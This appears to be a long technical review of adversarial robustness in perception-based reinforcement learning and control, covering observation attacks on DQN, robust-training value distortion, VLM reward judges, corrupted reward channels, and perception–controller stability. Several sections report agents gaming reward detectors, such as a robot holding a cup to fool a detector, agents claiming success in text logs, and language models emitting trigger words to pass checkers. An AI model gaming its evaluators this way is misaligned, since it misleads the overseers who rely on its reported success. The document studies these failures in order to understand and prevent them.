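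They then attacked a CartPole agent that had already learned to balance the pole and let it continue training. The agent soon recovered when the adversary attacked 20% or 40% of the steps, but at 80% and 100% it did not recover during the experiment. At these higher rates, its performance peaked early, while the memory still contained unperturbed transitions. The benefit of those transitions was gone after about 50,000 steps, when new data had replaced the whole memory. These results are consistent with a limit of one half, but any limit between 40% and 80% would fit equally well.

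### Small average errors and large local ones

A value network can be accurate for nearly every true state and still be easy to attack. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and action A's value is 1 higher than action B's in every state. A learned Q function is correct except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each one millionth wide, where it overestimates B by 1.1. Its average error for B is 0.000055, and it ranks the wrong action higher in 0.005% of states. But the intervals are 0.02 apart, so an adversary who can shift the observation by up to 0.01 can move it into one of them from any state.

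In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed an environment in which, for any positive δ, some Q function has an average error of at most δ and chooses the wrong action in a small fraction of states, roughly proportional to δ. Yet in almost every state, a permitted perturbation of the observation makes it choose a wrong action. The same holds if the errors are squared, or raised to any other finite power, before averaging.

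A small maximum error rules this out. If no estimate is wrong by more than δ, the network can prefer the wrong action only where the true action gap is at most 2δ. In the example with the 50 intervals, a maximum error below 0.5 would make every state safe. Li and colleagues' environment has a point where the best action changes, so states within ε of that point remain vulnerable. The vulnerable states have a total length of about 2ε, plus an amount that shrinks with δ.

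The theorem proves that a small average error does not guarantee robustness, but it does not show that trained networks contain thousands of narrow spikes. A network with many inputs can be vulnerable without them. An error in Q that varies smoothly with the pixels can be small on ordinary frames and still grow large when an adversary shifts every pixel slightly, because the many small changes add up, as they do in the linear classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues.

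The distinction matters for training because Q⋆ is unknown, so a DQN's distance from it cannot be measured. Training instead reduces the Bellman error, the difference between the DQN's current estimate and the target. If the Bellman error is at most δ for every state and action, the value error is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a maximum Bellman error of 0.01 guarantees that no value is wrong by more than 1. But the usual training objective is an average over visited states, and Li and colleagues proved that in some environments an average gives no such guarantee, because the average Bellman error can go to zero without the largest value error shrinking in proportion.

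Averaging over visited states adds another weakness, because states the agent seldom visits barely affect the average. An attack can lead the agent to those states, as it leads the corridor robot to cell 1.

Li and colleagues' guarantee for this weighted objective requires the agent to visit every combination of state and action with a density above some positive minimum. They consider this condition satisfied in practice because DQN takes random actions during training. But random actions can only lead to states that the environment can produce, and a perturbed video frame usually isn't one of them. An agent trained on clean frames may never see such a frame during training, so even a very small training error gives no guarantee for those frames.

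Visiting a state repeatedly may not correct its value either. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning* explains that each target comes from an earlier Q function, which may be wrong about the next state. Suppose the corridor robot values cell 3 at 5 instead of 10. Its estimate for stepping right in cell 2 then converges to 4.5 instead of 9, and the Bellman error in cell 2 is zero. More visits to cell 2 won't correct that estimate until the robot corrects its estimate for cell 3.

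One response is to bring perturbed inputs into training by searching for the largest error in the ball around each training state, instead of measuring the error only at the state itself. But the search can miss the worst point, and its result covers only the neighbourhoods of the sampled states.

### How robust training distorts values

Other defences are designed to keep the agent's action the same without requiring accurate value estimates. SA-DQN penalises the network unless the action with the highest estimated value for the true observation leads every other action by a margin c across the whole perturbation set. When two actions are nearly equal in value, this penalty conflicts with the ordinary learning objective, which pulls the estimates towards their targets.

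Suppose both actions have a target of 10 and c is 1. A strong penalty pushes the estimates apart to 10.5 and 9.5, so the preferred action is now 0.5 too high. If this happens at every later state, bootstrapping adds up the errors, as it does with noise, to a total of 0.5/(1 − γ), or 50 when γ = 0.99. The other action ends up 49 too high, because its target contains the same inflated future values. Double DQN does not prevent this, because its second set of weights is an older copy of the same network and has the same inflated margins.

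This is an upper limit for a simple case. The penalty has no effect where the preferred action already leads by more than c, so the inflation is greatest where the choice matters least. It can still affect important decisions earlier in an episode, because a route through many close choices accumulates more inflation than one with clear choices, and the agent may prefer that route for this reason alone.

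Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested trained Atari agents for distorted value estimates. In a chosen fraction of states, Korkmaz forced each agent to take the action with the second-highest estimated value, then measured how much of its possible score it lost, averaged over ten episodes. SA-DDQN agents lost more than agents with ordinary training. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's loss never exceeded 55%, even when Korkmaz replaced its action in a large fraction of states.

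Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training gives more accurate values for the actions an agent does not prefer. SA-DDQN may have ranked a poor action second when a better one was available. But the experiment does not compare the estimated loss from each replacement with the actual loss. If SA-DDQN estimated that its second choice was far worse than its first, a large drop in score would confirm the estimate. SA-DDQN may also have learned to play in a way that makes mistakes harder to recover from. Korkmaz hypothesizes that the emphasis on the top action could cause overestimation, which fits the calculation above.

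Misranked actions can also make a defended agent seem more robust than it is. An attack that uses the agent's own Q estimates to find the most harmful action will target the wrong action if training has distorted those estimates. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues preferred to learn a separate estimate of Q for their attack.

Defences that train on worst-case targets change the values deliberately, and in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues use the third target from the table above, with ŝ′ chosen as the worst observation in B(s′):

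Y = r + γ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, argmaxₐ Q(ŝ′, a))

If the adversary can only show observations that leave the best action unchanged, Q⋆ satisfies this equation exactly, so the values are not underestimated. With the full perturbation set, the values can be far below the clean ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example.

Whether the lower values lead to better decisions depends on how often the worst case occurs. Suppose the robot outside the icy hall could instead enter a room worth 30. With the worst-case target, the hall is worth 0, so the robot chooses the room. If its sensor works, the hall would have been worth 49.5, so the robot loses 19.5 by choosing the room. If the sensor falsely reports a dry floor, the robot gains 30. The room is better on average only if the chance of a false reading is above about 39%, but the worst-case target favors the room at any probability,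 as the maximin rule does.

Learning these values is also less reliable. Each pass of ordinary Q-learning over every state shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, but Li and colleagues show that their worst-case version does not guarantee this. They proved that repeated passes end up within 2γεL/(1 − γ) of Q⋆ if rewards and transitions change smoothly and the adversary is restricted to harmless observations, where L reflects how sharply the environment changes. With γ = 0.99 this is 198εL, so the bound allows a large error even when the budget ε is small.

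Value estimates that are too low can be harder to correct than those that are too high. An agent tries actions it overestimates and soon observes the lower reward, but it avoids actions it underestimates and so collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong. Double Q-learning has this problem on a smaller scale, because separating action selection from evaluation can push estimates below the true values. According to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, this underestimation may create several stable but suboptimal solutions, and training could settle on any of them.

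## When the reward is itself computed from perception

In the SA-MDP, a false observation changes what the agent does, but the reward still depends on the true state. A simulator can supply such a reward because it tracks the true state. A robot arm putting a cup on a shelf has no such record, so somebody has to look at each attempt and decide whether it worked. Developers increasingly leave that decision to a model that takes camera images. The model may be a success detector, which outputs yes or no, or a reward model, which outputs a score. Many of these models are vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. Developers also use VLMs to score computer and phone agents from screenshots of each run.

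The reward is computed from an image. If the gripper hides the cup, or the model misreads the image, the reward can be wrong even though the true state hasn't changed.

### Errors in training and errors in use

Reward errors during training change what the policy learns. It learns to do more of whatever the detector rewarded, and it keeps doing so after training even if a perfect detector replaces the original.

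A policy with frozen weights does not use a reward, so errors in the reward no longer affect its actions. They matter again if the agent plans by scoring imagined outcomes, searches among several attempts, or keeps learning. Suppose a robot succeeds on 10% of its attempts and retries until a detector reports success. The detector catches every success but also reports 10% of failures as successes. In 100 attempts, it would report 10 real successes and 9 false ones, so the robot stops on a real success only 53% of the time. If half of the robot's attempts succeeded, the figure would be 91%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans also favours plans whose scores are too high, just as taking the maximum over actions favours actions whose values are overestimated.

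A classifier has no counterpart to this at test time, because people fix its labels beforehand. Wrong labels can spoil its training, but it cannot seek out more mislabeled images. An agent's actions determine which images the detector scores, so the agent can seek out images that the detector scores wrongly.

### Random errors and one look-alike

Suppose a detector scores each attempt once. It misses a success with probability m and accepts a failure with probability f, however the agent behaves. A policy that truly succeeds with probability p then has a mean observed reward of

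p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − m − f)p

This rises with p whenever m + f is below 1, so the better policy still gets the higher reward.

Now suppose a detector makes only one mistake. It always reports success when the gripper holds the cup in front of the shelf, because from the camera's angle the cup seems to be standing on the shelf. The table compares this detector with one that makes random errors, with m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, assuming that the two honest policies never hold the cup in that position.

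| Policy | True success | Reward with random errors | Reward with one look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Honest, good | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Holds the cup in front of the shelf | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Training on the second detector favours the policy that never succeeds, and testing the detector beforehand might not reveal the problem. If the look-alike accounts for one in a hundred failures of a policy that doesn't exploit the detector, the measured false-positive rate is 1%. It rises to 100% once the policy learns to produce the look-alike every time. The policy acts as an adversary because reinforcement learning searches for scenes that the detector misjudges. This search can reach any scene the robot can physically bring about, not just those within an epsilon ball.

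Random errors can also change which policy is best if the detector scores every step. Suppose the episode ends only when the task is really finished, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the detector's false-positive rate f is 0.02. A robot that never finishes gets an average return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while one that finishes immediately gets at most 1.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed how to remove this bias when the error rates are known. For true rewards of 1 and 0, their method replaces the observed reward as follows:

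- observed 1 becomes (1 − f)/(1 − m − f)
- observed 0 becomes −f/(1 − m − f)

With m = 0.2 and f = 0.1, these values are 1.286 and −0.143. After a real success the average is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and after a real failure it is 0. Q-learning on the corrected rewards converges to the optimal values in a finite MDP, but it needs more data because the corrected rewards vary more. The sample bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m − f)², which is about 2 in this example and 100 when m + f = 0.9. At m + f = 1 the observed reward contains no information about success. The factor 1 − m − f also scales the learning signal when language models train on unreliable checkers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026).

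In one test, Wang and colleagues flipped CartPole's reward of +1 per step to −1 on 70% of steps. DQN averaged 17.2 out of 200 when trained on these rewards and 185.8 when trained with the correction. The observed reward averaged 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so the uncorrected agent probably learned to drop the pole as soon as possible.

When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them by taking the most common reward for each state and action as the true one. This works for occasional random flips, but it cannot detect the error caused by the cup in front of the shelf, because the detector scores that scene as a success every time and so the most common reward is wrong. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards and to noise that changes the optimal policy, but it still models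 the noise as random, with probabilities that depend on the true reward.

### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed reward errors that depend on the state. In its corrupt reward MDP, the agent sees the true state s, but a corruption function C_s turns the true reward into a possibly different observed one. This is roughly the reverse of the SA-MDP. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

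They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower reading is false, but the reward for baking a cake could equally be the false one.

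Limiting the corruption does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues constructed a class of environments with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can reach any state, stay there, and find plenty of real reward. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward and one that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true reward can both still lose nearly all the available reward. With 100 possibly corrupt states, this worst-case loss is 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state's high reading.

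The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For instance, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot how much reward showering gives. Suppose at most q states corrupt the reward information the agent receives in them. The agent can work out every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q observations are wrong, so the majority is right.

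This result applies to a sensor that fails in certain places, but not to a VLM that mistakes a hovering cup for one on a shelf, because the VLM will make the same mistake when it scores the recording again in a laboratory. The error depends on the scene being judged, and Everitt and colleagues themselves suggest that mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. A source that fails differently, such as a person or a contact sensor, helps against such an error.

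They also propose an agent that needs no extra information and picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the environment is as easy as the one above, the agent's long-run loss is at most about 0.06 per step. This guarantee depends on real high-reward states greatly outnumbering false ones, but in many robot tasks, real success is rare and there are many ways to fail.

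### How often the judges accept failures

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, but no detector exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. They read the reasoning of one of the stronger models and found that it tended to judge an attempt successful when the evidence was ambiguous. They did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

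*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 27 VLM judges with human verdicts on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents. Each judge received the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of failed runs, and the least accurate, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted 54%. On a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly runs that the human annotators had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of the failures and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98%.

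The judges relied more on the text than on the screenshots. Varying which screenshots they received changed accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the text record lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. This is a serious weakness in a training reward, because the agent writes part of that record and could learn to claim success convincingly. *ZeroGUI* (2025) therefore hides the agent's responses from the judge. Doing so may lower accuracy only slightly, since it fell by 1.8 points when Sun and colleagues removed only the reasoning and kept the actions.

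Combining several judges helps little. A majority vote of the three best judges in *OSReward* was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because they tended to fail on the same hard runs. The robot detectors in *FailBench* shared fewer errors, but a vote among the top three still scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one.

Using a different source of evidence helped more. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the application itself. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the verifier accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a VLM judge, but it reached a verdict on only 82% of runs. For a robot, which has no application state to query, the nearest equivalent is probably a force or touch sensor.

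### What the errors do to the trained policy

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task. The starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. With rewards from a person, these rates rose to 75% and 90%. With the team's own reward model they reached 50% and 80%, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a more general robotics model, 10% and 45%. With so few trials, the gap between 75% and 50% could be chance, but the gap between 75% and 10% is too large for that. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. Neither experiment separates false positives from false negatives.

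*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It reports training the same agent on the easier AndroidWorld tasks with four reward sources:

| Reward source | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

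GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate at judging whether runs succeeded, but 93.7% of the runs GPT-5.2 accepted were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's stricter verdicts did 2.7 points better than the one trained on Qwen's. This is weak evidence that stricter verdicts help, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

Other experiments found agents exploiting the errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained on a VLM's verdicts collected increasing reward on an assembly task without completing it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of physical-world agents, describes a policy whose success rate rose by 10.2 points when it trained against a learned reward model. Its rate of failures involving the wrong object also rose, by 10.9 points, which could not be seen from the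 success rate alone. With the simulator's own signal, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which was not significant.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the effects of missing and false rewards in games where real rewards are rare. They began with correct rewards for reaching each subgoal. In one version they deleted a percentage of these rewards. In the other they kept them all and added a small one-off reward at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage adds more false rewards than it deletes true ones.

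Their results with real VLM rewards also point to false positives as a problem. In Minigrid, a game of navigating between objects, an agent without a VLM reward scored 24.9, and adding one cut the score to 12.4. A stricter version gave a reward only once, above a high confidence threshold, and gave smaller rewards for instructions that the VLM marked as fulfilled too often. It raised the score to 37.5. In Crafter, a survival game, the same change lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, so a stricter reward can also remove useful rewards.

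The best-controlled comparison uses text instead of images. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and added controlled errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors at moderate rates only slowed learning, and so did systematic false negatives, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

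Systematic false positives did lasting damage to the model's accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", true accuracy stalled below the level the model reached with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code-like text with made-up output instead of calculating. A checker that accepted wrong answers only on one side of the correct value did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so the initial error rate did not predict the outcome.

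The reason for the asymmetry also applies to images. An agent can seek out a false positive, whereas a false negative gives it a reason to succeed in another way. If the detector never recognises a cup placed with its handle to the left, the robot can turn the cup round. False negatives do lasting harm when no other way exists, as when a detector rejects every success on a task. Even when another way exists, each missed success wastes a robot's time, and *TinyV* (2025) gives a proof that false negatives slow learning in language models.

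So false positives did more harm than false negatives in these experiments, mainly when the false positives were systematic and the agent could reproduce them. This favours strict detectors, as long as they still recognise enough successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a VLM detector whose developers tuned its instructions and cut its false-positive rate on a set of demonstration clips from 26.1% to 0%, but it then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

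Occasional checks against the truth can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, the stalled models mostly recovered. The collapsing model needed it on every second step. For a robot, a person would then have to judge half of the training batches, which is much of the work the detector was supposed to save.

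## A learned perception module feeding a controller

In many cars and robots, a perception module estimates a few physical quantities from the camera image, such as the car's position in its lane, and a separate controller uses that estimate to choose the steering. The estimate is almost never exactly right, so, as with other continuous actions, the number of changed actions matters less than whether an error shrinks or grows as it passes from the estimate to the steering, the car's next position and the next image.

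Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the lane centre, the module reports x + e, where e is its error, and the controller removes half of the reported offset at each step. The next offset is x − 0.5(x + e). If the module always reads 0.2 m too far to the right, the car settles 0.2 m left of the centre. If the error is instead −1.2x, a car 0.1 m to the right seems to be 0.02 m to the left. The error at that point is 0.12 m, smaller than in the first case, but the controller steers the wrong way and the offset grows by 10% at every step.

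### Staying near the training data

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) worked out when such a loop is safe. They assume that the engineer already knows how the vehicle responds to its controls and has to learn only how to estimate position from images. Their guarantee combines two bounds.

The first describes the perception module, which is accurate near its training data and gets worse with distance:

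e ≤ R₀ + S·D

Here e is the size of the perception error, D is the distance from the nearest state in the training data, R₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S is the most the error can grow per unit of distance. The bound applies only within some radius r of the training data.

The second describes the controller:

D ≤ D₀ + G·e

D₀ is how far wind or an unfamiliar route would take the vehicle from the training data if perception were perfect. G is the largest deviation that perception errors of size 1 can cause.

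Each bound depends on the other. The module is accurate if the car stays near the training data, and the car stays there if the module is accurate. Substituting the first into the second gives

D ≤ (D₀ + G·R₀) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is below 1. One extra centimetre of perception error can push the car G centimetres further out, which can add another S·G centimetres of error. If S·G is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the total is finite. Mathematicians call such a loop a contraction. The resulting limit on D must also be no larger than r. The reasoning is not circular, because the car's position depends only on earlier errors, so the bounds can be applied one step at a time. The matching limit on the perception error is (R₀ + S·D₀)/(1 − S·G), although the published formula leaves out the S in front of D₀.

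In the lane example, suppose the training images come from the lane centre, with R₀ = 0.1 m and S = 0.5, and gusts push the car by up to 0.1 m per step. The table compares four controllers that use the same perception module.

| Share of reported offset removed per step | G | Limit on distance from centre | Limit on perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 m | 0.3 m |
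| 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.8 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.5 | 3 | None | None |

All four controllers would be stable with perfect perception, but the last one may not be with this module. If the module overstates every offset by half, that controller overshoots the centre at every step and ends up 1.25 times as far away on the other side. The controller in the third row has no guarantee either if the engineer measured S only within 1 m of the centre.

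An image perturbation matters here only to the extent that it can move the estimate. If tampering can add up to 0.2 m to the error at any position, R₀ rises to 0.3 m. The loop doubles the added error, so the limit in the first row rises by 0.4 m, from 0.6 m to 1 m.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be known and linear. The basic version also assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, so values of R₀ and S measured in dry weather may not apply in rain. Estimating S requires dense sampling around every training point. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. With four dimensions and a spacing of a tenth of the radius, each training point needs about 10,000 samples. The safety margin on the estimate also depends on a smoothness constant that cannot be determined from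 the data alone.

Conditions of this kind are often far stricter than necessary. Dean and colleagues proved that theirs is not for one class of systems, because some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable when S·G reaches 1. The error of −1.2x in the lane example is such a function. G is 1 there, so any slope below 1 would have been safe.

The experiments used simulated vehicles that had to follow a repeating path. One was a blurry white circle in a 64-by-64 image. The other was a car in the driving simulator CARLA. Two perception systems were used to locate the car from dashboard images, a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a system that matches visual landmarks against a stored map. The experiments compared controllers that met the contraction condition with standard designs that treated perception error as ordinary sensor noise. Over 200 runs, the controllers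 that met the condition stayed near the training data, while the standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed and the car was lost. Both vehicles had very simple dynamics, essentially those of a point mass that the controller could push in two directions, so the experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it on a realistic car.

### Tuning an estimator to its noise

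One of those standard designs was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last one and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new sensor reading. The fraction it moves is the gain K, which the filter sets to minimise the mean squared error for an assumed amount of sensor noise.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, asked what happens when that assumption is wrong, for instance because the module learned its noise statistics in clear weather and now operates in rain. A single step shows the problem. Let the prediction have an error variance of 1 and the reading a noise variance of R. After the update,

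error variance = (1 − K)² + K²R

If R is 0.1, the best gain is about 0.91.

| Gain | Error variance if R = 0.1 | Error variance if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gain tuned to low noise is three times as accurate as the cautious gain of 0.5 when noise is low, but worse than ignoring the sensor when noise is high. The cautious gain is the better of the two when R exceeds about 0.42.

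The formula also illustrates the idea behind the general proof. When R increases by a small amount, the error variance increases by K² times that amount, so K² measures the filter's sensitivity to a change in the noise. As K rises from 0 to the Kalman gain, the filter becomes both more accurate and more sensitive. For systems with many dimensions and repeated updates, Al Makdah and colleagues looked for the least sensitive filter whose ordinary error does not exceed a given ceiling. At the solution, any small change in the gain that reduces the error also increases the sensitivity. Lowering the ceiling therefore always raises the lowest achievable sensitivity. The Kalman filter has the lowest possible error, so it is the most sensitive of these filters.

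A filter can have low sensitivity and still perform badly. With a gain of 0, it is immune to perturbations only because it ignores its observations, like the coin-tossing policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. The sensitivity measure also differs from the worst case in an SA-MDP because it averages over random noise of a given variance instead of taking the most harmful reading.

In a simulated vehicle, the controller with the Kalman filter followed its path more closely than one with a less sensitive filter when the noise variance was 0.1, the assumed value, but less closely when it was 2.5. Al Makdah and colleagues then tested six filters on perception errors from CARLA in clear and rainy weather. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather had the largest percentage increase in error in rain. Using percentages makes this result more likely, because the increase is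 divided by the clear-weather error, which is smallest for the most accurate filter.

Control engineers already knew that optimal designs could be fragile. When a linear-quadratic controller measures the whole state directly, its loop stays stable even if the actuator is much stronger than in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimates the state. It gives an example with two state variables in which, for some choices of the design weights, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 1% stronger than in the model. Because the example has one actuator and one sensor, a sensor that reads just over 1% too high has the same effect.

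### Whether robustness must cost ordinary performance

Al Makdah and colleagues proved that these filters always face this trade-off, but it can be small. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds its size for linear systems facing a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances. The trade-off is small when the controls can easily move every part of the state, and large when disturbances can strongly excite some part of the system under the ordinary controller. For estimation, the corresponding property is observability, meaning how clearly the readings reveal each part of the state. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) had already linked observability to a filter's robustness. In the 2023 simulations, the trade-off was worse for a system that was both hard to control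 and hard to observe than for systems with only one of these weaknesses.

Al Makdah and colleagues compare their theorem with similar claims about classifiers, including *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). In a simplified version of that paper's argument, a classifier can distinguish two classes using one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, and that classifier is then nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only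 the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for policies, namely that the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. The results are compatible because they start from different premises:

| Result | Ordinary conditions | What a perturbation does |
|---|---|---|
| Al Makdah and colleagues | Noisy readings with known statistics | Changes how informative the readings are |
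| Tsipras and colleagues | Some evidence is strong and some weak | Reverses the weak evidence |
| Li and colleagues | The agent observes the true state | Leaves the best action unchanged |

Li and colleagues' premise fails in the filtering example. With a perfect sensor the best gain is 1, but when R is 2, that gain gives an error variance of 2, the highest of any gain considered here. Every change in the reading also changes the estimate, and usually the best steering angle, so almost no perturbation leaves the right action unchanged.

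The classification example comes closer to Li and colleagues' conclusion if the adversary's budget is smaller. An adversary who can shift each feature by only 0.01 reduces the average of the weak features from three standard deviations to two. The classifier that uses them is still right 97.7% of the time, so it is more accurate than the cautious one with or without the attack.

Robustness therefore requires some loss of performance when a perturbation destroys information that the best ordinary policy uses, and when the agent has to commit to one rule before knowing which conditions it will face. The agent can sometimes avoid the second loss by detecting the conditions. For example, a filter that could detect the rain would use a gain of 0.91 in clear weather and 0.33 in rain. Its error variance would be 0.09 in clear weather and 0.67 in rain, a combination that no fixed gain can achieve.

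### Aircraft separation with degraded satellite navigation

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a learned policy. The study simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Every second, a policy trained with PPO made each drone slow down, hold its speed or speed up, based on the positions and speeds that the drones reported from satellite navigation. Buildings and jamming can corrupt those reports. At full strength, the simulated adversary could shift each position coordinate by 60 m and each speed by 2 m/s, using errors chosen to make approaching aircraft seem safely apart. Two drones passing within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision.

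Zongo and Wei left the policy as it was and changed its input. For each pair of drones, they computed the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the reports, given an assumed level of error, and gave those to the policy. At their recommended setting, the positions in the input are up to 84 m closer together along each coordinate than the reported ones. The table lists near-collisions per episode over 100 episodes at each level of degradation.

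| Degradation | Reported positions | Worst-case positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. With accurate navigation, however, near-collisions increased from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, probably because drones slowed for conflicts that did not exist. Those rates correspond to about 2 and 8 events, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Always assuming the largest possible error also produced more near-collisions than the unfiltered policy when navigation was accurate. Assuming too small an error gave hardly any protection at higher levels of degradation.

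They also used the same worst-case positions in a second filter, which overrode the policy's actions. It predicted the safety margin one second ahead from the distance and closing speed, and replaced any action that would shrink the margin by more than 20%. This made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei argue that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a rule based on a one-second prediction interrupts those manoeuvres. The action filter would still be easier to certify, since its rule doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. Neither filter covers errors in heading, since Zongo and Wei assumed the heading was correct.

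### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

The worst-case positions are deliberately inaccurate estimates, yet they led to safer flying. This could not happen in LQG control, where the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is best for every choice of control costs. Engineers call this the separation principle, and Dean and colleagues note that it fails when errors are worst-case instead of random. An estimator's average error is then a poor guide to how well the vehicle will drive.

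Standard scores for object detectors have a similar weakness, since they penalize missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the planned path. They trained a neural planner on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. They ran the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured the difference between the two predicted distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In scenes where the new and standard scores ranked mistakes differently, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

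Like the total variation distance in Zhang and colleagues' bound, this score measures changes in behaviour but not how harmful they are. It also depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same planner.

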